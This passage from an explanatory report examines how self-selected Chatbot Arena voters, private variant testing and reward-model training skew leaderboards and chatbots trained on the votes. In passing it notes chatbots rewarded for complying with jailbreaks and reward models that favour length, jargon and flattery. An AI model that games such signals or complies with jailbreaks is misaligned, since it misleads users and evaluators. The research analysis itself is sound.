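With 27 variants, τ = 20 and *s* = 5, the real gain is about 39 points and luck adds about 2. Fresh votes would remove only the 2 points from luck. Arena considers the real gain legitimate because it believes a benchmark should help companies find their best model.

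But the 39 points measure appeal to the arena's visitors. If the variants' appeal to the target population varies just as much but correlates at 0.5 with their appeal to visitors, the chosen variant gains about 19 points with that population. The company has then picked a model partly for the tastes of a self-selected crowd, and it could not discover this by collecting more votes from the same crowd.

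The tested version of a model can differ from the public one, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the downloadable version.

Outsiders can't correct a published score for private testing because they don't know how many variants a company tried or how similar they were. Related models make many of the same mistakes on tests with fixed questions, so they need a smaller correction than the same number of independent models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. In an arena,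 each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so the random errors in their scores are probably closer to independent.

Arena also denied favouritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. Even if the policy is open to everyone, it mostly benefits companies with many versions to test.

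### What Arena has changed since

By October 2026, Arena had adopted few of the study's proposals, judging by its policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Arena gives scores of unreleased models to the company in private, and the company may withdraw a model |
| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | No limit except the system's capacity |
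| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Draw pairs so as to reduce uncertainty | Usually an even chance for each public model, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience |
| List all retired models | A public list |

An earlier version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of 30 April 2026, cited showing new and leading models more often as an example of these adjustments. The October version omits this example. Both versions state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever probabilities the site sets. That can be true only of bias from how models are drawn, not of bias from who votes.

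In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. The "preliminary" label that Arena introduced in September 2025 covers any model first tested under a code name, but it lasts until there are "enough" fresh votes, and Arena has not published how many that is. If Arena pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones reduces an 11-point advantage from luck to just under 7 points. Discarding the old votes would remove that advantage at once. Arena showed that it could do this in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

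Companies must now also confirm in writing that a model with an early public score is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. This rule addresses the problem with Llama 4 but not the problem of companies choosing among variants.

### What the operators leave out of their releases

Filters for personal data remove some kinds of request more than others. For compar:IA, Termignon and colleagues use a language model to look for personal or sensitive information and drop the whole conversation, with its votes, if it finds any. This removes about 5 percent of conversations. They don't report which topics lose the most, but letters, CVs and medical questions are likely candidates. Suppose such requests make up 10 percent of conversations, and the filter removes 30 percent of them and 2.2 percent of the rest. The total loss is then about 5 percent, but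 their share falls from 10 to 7.4 percent.

Licences further limit the data available for training. The French state publishes compar:IA under an open licence, but developers may not train models on answers from proprietary models or from some open-weight ones. The site has 104 models, 29 of them proprietary, so if it showed them all equally often, 52 percent of battles would include no proprietary model. The restrictions on open-weight models would reduce that share. Developers who follow the licence therefore train on votes between weaker or less familiar models, although the prompts remain available.

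Withholding some WildChat conversations for a benchmark matters much less. These conversations make up 1.4 percent of the first edition, so their absence can't have changed any category's share by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The standard release of WildChat-4.8M also omits flagged conversations, which is more serious for some questions. Kireyev needed the restricted full edition to study refusals because most of the useful cases are in the flagged conversations.

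Singh and colleagues found that Arena's public datasets omit battles with privately tested variants. Arena's policy guarantees only that at least 20 percent of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80 percent could include an unreleased one. The releases also leave out duplicate prompts, so they understate how often visitors enter the same test questions. In Cohere's unfiltered records, removing duplicates and near-duplicates would have cut an average of 20 percent of the prompts.

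In its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share the model names and results for all votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July of that year. In both 2026 versions, it promises only "a fraction" of the data but still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Besides the smaller sets with text, Singh and colleagues used a public log of 1.9 million battles without text that ends in January 2025. This log amounts to about 2 percent of the 82 million votes Arena reported in June 2026. Outsiders can use such a sample to test the scoring formula, but not to check which votes the operators excluded. Since September 2025, for example, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

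### What missing fields prevent

LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers or timestamps, so nobody outside LMSYS can count its heavy users, follow one person's requests or see how the prompts changed between April and August 2023. LMSYS also let visitors adjust the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, but did not record their choices. Two answers from the same model may therefore differ because of their settings. compar:IA keeps only short-term session numbers, so a voter who returns a month later looks like a new person.

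Kireyev's results show how much a user identifier can change the uncertainty of an estimate. One group of about 30,000 risky WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo qualified for his main analysis because its 95 percent interval was at most 12 percentage points wide when he treated every conversation as independent. When he grouped them by hashed address, the interval was 28 points wide, running from −5.9 to +22.2. For this estimate, the 30,000 conversations gave no more information than about 5,500 independent ones would.

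For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Kireyev could only group conversations with nearly identical prompts. This method groups the conversations of a person who sends the same text many times, but not those of a person who asks many different questions. It also combines strangers who pasted the same jailbreak. LMSYS must have had better records, since it counted its visitors' IP addresses. It could let researchers calculate the effective sample size without identifying anyone by publishing how many addresses had one conversation, how many had two, and so on.

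## What reward models learn from this data

A reward model trained on arena votes predicts which of two answers a visitor would choose. Its input includes the prompt and both answers but no information about the visitor, so its scores depend on who voted.

### The training loss

Let *r(x, y)* be the model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. For each vote, *y⁺* is the answer the visitor chose and *y⁻* is the one the visitor rejected. Developers usually adjust the model to minimise

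$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does for two chatbots. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the choices visitors made.

Now take one prompt with two answers, A and B. Let *p* be A's share of the votes and *d* the gap between A's score and B's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the loss in terms of such shares, which for this single pair gives

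$$L(d) = -p\,\log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this curve is σ(*d*) − *p*. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the vote share:

$$d^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the earlier example where enthusiasts vote more often than other visitors, A won 60 percent of the votes although only 46 percent of visitors preferred it. A reward model fitted to those votes scores A 0.41 above the other answer, whereas one fitted to the preferences of all visitors would score it 0.16 below. A chatbot trained on the vote-based scores therefore learns to favour the less popular answer.

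A developer who knew which votes came from enthusiasts could correct the error by reweighting the votes in the loss, but Arena's public data doesn't label those votes. Multiplying each enthusiast vote by 0.3 and every other vote by 2.4 would restore the 46 percent share and the gap of −0.16.

Ties can cause a similar error, because the loss has no term for them. In the earlier example where 80 percent of battles are ties, counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A a gap of 0.08, while discarding the ties gives a gap of 0.41.

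On a real arena, nearly every prompt gets only one vote, and the formula would give an infinite gap for a single vote. But developers often train for only one or two passes over the data, and the same weights produce every score. The gap for one pair therefore reflects votes on many similar prompts and answers.

Training a chatbot on the scores can then turn a small majority into a large one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, give the formula that this kind of training approximates:

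$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

π is the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, before and after training, and β sets how strongly the training follows the scores. Suppose the original chatbot gives A and B equally often. With β = 1 and a gap of +0.41, the trained chatbot gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the votes. With β = 5, it gives A 88 percent of the time. With the correct gap of −0.16 and β still at 5, it would give A 31 percent of the time.

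### Groups that disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

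Suppose that 80 percent of the customers are from high-income families and all prefer the other content, while the remaining 20 percent are low-income students who all prefer the grant information. The answer with the grant gets 20 percent of the votes and scores 1.39 below the alternative. If low-income students were 60 percent of the customers, it would score 0.41 above the alternative. If the company wants to serve students in general, the difference between these two results is an error caused by self-selection.

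Even a perfect sample would also leave an error, because votes don't record how strong a preference is. If the grant information is worth 10 units to each low-income student and wastes 1 unit of each other student's attention, including it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. The reward model still scores the answer that includes it 1.39 lower, even if exactly 80 percent of the target population comes from high-income families.

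Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when a prompt has more than two possible answers, a reward model ranks them by Borda count, which is each answer's average share of the votes against the alternatives. The result assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, that votes are unlimited and that the model can fit any scores.

This means that the order of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

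| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A scores higher than B when the data include only those two, but B scores higher than A once C is included, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The operators' choice of which chatbots to show can therefore change what a reward model learns from the same visitors.

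It also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. If the 60 percent who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 percent and A comes first. Organised voters could use this tactic on an arena without voting against the answer they want to win.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the model to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. On a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without any information about which criterion each rater had used. Ranking answers by a cautious estimate from the distribution also made the model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreak prompts. On arena votes, the method could reveal that voters disagree about an answer, but the distribution would still give the most weight to the people who voted most.

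### Rare kinds of request

A skewed mix of prompts affects a reward model differently from a skewed mix of people, because the model's input includes the prompt. In the earlier example, a style wins 70 percent of votes on programming requests and 40 percent on everything else. With enough data, a flexible model can learn a reward gap of +0.85 for programming and −0.41 for other requests, so the share of programming in the data does no harm.

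A model that fails to separate the two kinds of request learns from the pooled share. In the skewed data that share was 58 percent, which gives a gap of +0.32 for every request. This is too low for programming and has the wrong sign for everything else. Real reward models probably fall between these two cases and are likely to do worst on the requests with the fewest votes.

Even a large dataset can contain few votes on a topic such as health. If a set of 100,000 votes had the same mix of requests as LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 1,400 votes would concern health and 13,200 programming. A vote share among the health questions would have a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for programming. Those 1,400 votes would be enough to measure one broad preference, such as whether people like long answers about health, but far too few to learn what people want from answers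 about each illness.

Some subjects are missing altogether. *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats the observation that, in the 33,000 arena conversations released in 2023, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* but none mentions Chaucer. A reward model trained on these votes has to score an answer about Chaucer by extrapolating from other subjects and from whatever its underlying language model had already learned.

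### Chatbots trained on the logs and votes

In the earliest experiment on this data, in 2023, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, to imitate the answers in two subsets of the LMSYS conversations, without using a reward model. One subset had 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The other had 39,000 conversations with open models, which the researchers selected using visitors' votes.

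| Model | Training data (tokens) | MMLU | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before this training | – | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| "Upvote-7B" | 19 million | 45.0 | 5.86 |
| "HighQuality-7B" | 33 million | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on ShareGPT | 370 million | 49.8 | 6.17 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and MT-bench scores are out of 10. Zheng and colleagues attribute Upvote-7B's lower scores to the open models' weaker answers, but Upvote-7B was also trained on little more than half as much text as HighQuality-7B. Measuring what the votes contributed would have required a third model, trained on randomly chosen answers from open models. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the conversations may contain questions from both tests.

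In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues ran a larger experiment to see how much a company gains from having Arena's data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of the training mix that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

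| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain the increase. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge, so the result is not evidence about scores on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's. But that correlation describes how the test ranks different chatbots, and training on Arena data could raise a model's ArenaHard score more than its appeal to human voters.

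Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to Arena. The evidence for harm is weak, since the model trained with the most Arena data scored only 0.6 points below the model trained with none, and above the model trained with 30 percent. A short round of training on chats would also be unlikely to improve the knowledge that MMLU tests. A better test would use ordinary requests from people outside Arena. If the gain were much smaller there, the model would have adapted to Arena's visitors, whereas an equally large gain would mean that Arena's data is good training data in general.

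Chat logs without votes can still contain signs of what users liked or disliked, such as thanks or complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether this feedback is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini find it in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, then used a method called KTO to train two models towards the kinds of answers users praised and away from those they criticised. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's own answers to randomly chosen prompts, ignoring the feedback.

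| Training | Vicuna, MT-bench | Mistral, MT-bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| Feedback in WildChat | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, LMSYS prompts | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| New answers, WildChat prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |

WildBench is a set of harder questions from the same source as WildChat. User feedback helped Mistral, especially when it came from WildChat, but made Vicuna worse on WildBench. New answers from a better model helped in every case, so the prompts were useful even where the feedback was not.

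Users caused part of the problem by praising the model for successful jailbreaks, since training on that praise rewards the model for complying. The classifier was also unreliable. On fully labelled conversations, only 61 percent of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36 percent of the actual feedback. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method would work with accurate labels, or whether feedback from more typical users would be cleaner.

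### Llama 4 Maverick and commercial use

In April 2025, Meta reached second place on the leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public model. TechCrunch reported that this version was "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

LMArena criticised Meta for not making the customisation clear. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, it added that it had helped Meta with testing before the release, "like we have helped many other model providers in the past".

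The episode does not show how Meta produced the entry, so it does not prove that training on arena votes spoils a model, although people often cite it as proof. Meta could have trained a reward model on votes, written instructions for a chattier style, or kept the most popular of the 27 variants it had tested, without using any votes as training data. The entry lost places when Arena controlled for tone and emoji, which fits the view that part of its appeal was stylistic.

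Singh and colleagues point out that companies can also use arena data indirectly, by using the prompts to decide how much mathematics or code to include in their training data, or to generate similar synthetic data. Given how valuable a high rank is, they think companies probably do this, but they have no direct evidence from inside the companies.

According to *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025), Arena's operators argue that this use is beneficial because the data helps companies optimise for the preferences of millions of people. Any benefit to everyone else depends on how similar those millions are to the people who will use the product.

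### Reward models that exaggerate

Many open reward models learn from compilations of several datasets, which makes it hard to trace a model's preference to any one crowd. The collection behind Skywork's reward models, for example, includes HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard, and Preference700K, another widely used compilation, merges eight sources. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether four reward models trained on Skywork's data overvalue five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

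The researchers had a language model rewrite ordinary answers, adding one of the features to each and keeping the rest the same. For length, lists and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and for four of the five features the judges were paid Prolific participants. Averaged over the features, the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4 percent of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half of the time.

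The training data contained some of these preferences in weaker form. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences. Across the five features, having a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's.

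Part of this exaggeration comes from how the test counts choices. A vote share of 54.4 percent corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. But if two answers differ only in jargon, a perfectly fitted model will score the one with jargon slightly higher every time, and the test will record a 100 percent preference. If each person has a 54.4 percent chance of choosing the answer with jargon, the majority of three people will choose it in only about 57 percent of pairs. A model can therefore predict individual votes correctly and still look far more biased than the voters.

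This can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness. The reward models and the participants disagreed on more than half of those pairs, which suggests that they tended to have opposite preferences. More likely, technical terms in the training data often came with expert answers, which people chose for their content, and the models learned to reward the vocabulary. For lists, the reward models and the participants had similar preferences.

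To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. They also included examples from Chatbot Arena in the reward models' training data so that it would stay close to ordinary conversations. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, although it rose slightly for lists and flattery.

Reward models trained on the Skywork collection overvalue style even though it is not a set of arena votes, so a model can learn to do this without self-selected voters. The participants were also self-selected, so the gap between them and the models doesn't measure how arena visitors differ from the public.

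In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used arena votes to test reward models rather than to train them. From the 140,000 votes that Arena released in 2025, they selected English conversations with one exchange, no code and a clear winner. They kept only pairs in which the visitor had chosen the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. They drew 1,000 of these pairs and checked how often five open reward models also preferred the shorter answer.

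| Reward model | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 1.7B) | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2 (7B) | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% |

The edit changes only the reward model's last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The researchers found directions in that representation that track features such as length or confidence, and reduced the layer's weight on them.

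The test leaves out every vote for the longer answer, so the original average of 32.8 percent, though lower than a coin toss would score, does not show that the models predict votes worse than chance overall. Suppose that, among all pairs with a shorter and a longer answer, the shorter one wins 80 percent of votes in 30 percent of pairs and 30 percent of votes in the rest. The best possible predictor picks the shorter answer in the first group and the longer one in the second, and is right about 73 percent of all votes. On the votes that the shorter answer won, it is right only 53 percent of the time. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 percent on this test but predict visitors' preferences poorly.

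Interpreting the scores properly would also require results on a matching set of pairs in which the longer answer won. But the original models' scores range from 20 to 51 percent on the same votes, so they can't all predict Arena visitors' votes well. The differences must come from something other than the visitors, such as the models' training data or underlying language models.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also showed that a reward model's bias toward longer answers passes to the chatbots trained with it. When they trained Qwen3-4B with the RM-Mistral reward model, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5, which judged the results, rated the answers as more verbose but hardly better, and their quality score rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With the edited reward model, the answers averaged 285 words and scored 4.53. Llama 3.2 3B also became wordier with the original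 reward model, but its quality improved about equally with both reward models.

### CHARM and Arena's crowd as the standard

Some researchers treat Arena's scores as the correct answer and adjust reward models to agree with them. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, noticed that reward models score certain chatbots much higher than Arena's visitors do. The clearest case was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with extra training on preferences, called SimPO. They corrected for this by comparing it with GPT-4o mini:

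1. Both chatbots answer 20,000 prompts from Preference700K, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The two chatbots' Arena scores give the share of battles that Gemma should win.
3. The researchers find a single number Δ to add to all of Gemma's scores so that its average predicted win rate matches that share.
4. They use the shifted scores to decide which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model on these new labels.

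If *sᵢᴳ* and *sᵢᴿ* are the scores of Gemma and GPT-4o mini on prompt *i*, and *E* stands for an Arena score, Δ has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^{G} + \Delta - s_i^{R}\big) \approx \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R - E_G)/400}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives Gemma an 80 percent chance of winning on every prompt, while the Arena scores imply 45 percent. Then Δ is log(0.45/0.55) − log(0.80/0.20), or about −1.59. Real scores vary between prompts, so the shift reverses the labels only where Gemma had a narrow lead.

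The correction improved Skywork's reward model on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can tell good answers from subtly worse ones. The model's accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7 to 73.9 percent. Training on the same pairs without the shift left it at 68.9 percent, so the gain came from the Arena scores. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model also scored 2.4 points higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Across five reward models, the average gain on RM-Bench was only 0.74 points, and the model that had disagreed least with Arena got slightly worse.

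These results are evidence in favour of Arena's votes, because neither RM-Bench nor IFEval uses those votes to decide what is correct. If the votes reflected only the quirks of one crowd, using them to correct models would be unlikely to help on either benchmark. Zhu, Tan and colleagues also report that the corrected models agree better with "human preferences", but they measure this as agreement with Arena's own scores, which were the target of the correction.

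The CHARM paper justifies using Arena by assuming that it represents "a universal distribution of real-world prompts". The evidence on what visitors ask contradicts this. The crowd's tastes could also enter a reward model through CHARM's reference model, GPT-4o mini, which lost places when LMSYS controlled for style. If GPT-4o mini's Arena score includes a bonus for style, CHARM passes that bonus on. The single shift Δ would also penalise Gemma by the same amount on every topic, including those where it deserves its high scores.

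Researchers could also calculate Δ without Arena, using the census-weighted scores of a recruited panel such as HUMAINE, if the panel had judged both chatbots. The difference between this value and the one from Arena would show how much Δ depends on the choice of crowd for that pair.

### The influence of the underlying language model

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a lot of text, and it keeps some of the leanings it had before it was trained on votes. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma tended to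 favour words about relationships, such as "love".

The same difference was present in the original language models. To see whether preference data could remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings. They used either Skywork's 77,000 preferences or between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from another collection, Unified Feedback. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. The choice of collection had little effect, but the amount of data mattered, and it took about 100,000 preferences to bring the two families close together.

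Training on 100,000 preferences did not close the gap between Qwen, a Chinese model family, and the other two families. Arena's public releases are near or below that size. Even the 2025 set would have only about 98,000 votes with a winner if three in ten were ties. Other researchers trained two reward models on more than 630,000 preferences, and the two still differed strikingly. However, their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

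This is the best evidence against blaming a reward model's values on the people who voted, but it doesn't show that the choice of people is unimportant. Christian and colleagues compared two general collections, not the votes of self-selected visitors with those of a representative panel. They also measured one-word answers to questions about values. Few votes on code or recipes contain any information about whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward model's answer to that question comes largely from the original language model. Votes contain far more information about length and formatting, because almost every pair of answers differs in them.

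*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's scores depend on both its base language model and its training data. Reward models scored answers from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did, even when the comparison was separated by training data. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open chatbots, also scored Tulu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork's data did. The source of the preferences can therefore affect some scores, even if it made little difference to the words that Christian and colleagues studied.

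A comparison with opinion surveys also gives results that self-selection alone would not predict. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put survey questions to seven open reward models and converted the scores for the possible replies into percentages. She compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans and with the participants in PRISM. The measure of agreement is

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{D\big(\text{model}(q), \text{group}(q)\big)}{D_{\max}}\right)$$

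where *Q* is the set of questions and *D* is the distance between the two sets of percentages, so 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement depended most on the choice of reward model. One model's agreement with PRISM's participants as a whole was 0.93, and another's was only 0.73. But the American groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Average agreement was highest with people from the South and people with less formal education, and it was also high with people with incomes below $30,000. These are not the groups one would expect at the top if reward models had mainly learned the opinions of technology enthusiasts.

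Those rankings may partly reflect the method. If a reward model gives all replies similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal and therefore closest to those of the most evenly divided group. Elle tested a mixture of reward models and did not train any on arena votes for comparison. The study shows that reward models represent some groups better than others, but not whether the difference comes from the people who supplied the preferences.

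### An experiment that would isolate self-selection

None of these training experiments varies only who judged the answers. Researchers could do this by paying a recruited panel to judge the 33,000 battles that LMSYS released in 2023. This would cost about $25,000 at the roughly 77 cents per judgment that an earlier study paid on Prolific, or more if the answers were long. They would then train two reward models from the same language model, one on the visitors' votes and one on the panel's.

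The two models would differ somewhat by chance, even if both crowds had the same tastes. Training two more models on separate random halves of the visitors' votes would roughly show the size of such differences. The researchers would also need to run the experiment with more than one language model, since 33,000 votes are too few to override what a model learned earlier.

If only the visitors' model rewarded padding, self-selection would be the likely cause. If both models rewarded it equally, another explanation, such as the training method, would be more likely. The panel would still be judging answers to visitors' prompts, so measuring the effect of the prompts would require a second round with prompts from ordinary chatbot users.

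Researchers could run a smaller version with existing data by training one reward model on the experts' choices in MultiPref and another on the non-experts'. This would test the effect of expertise rather than self-selection, but it would show how much a modest difference between two groups of judges affects the reward models' scores.
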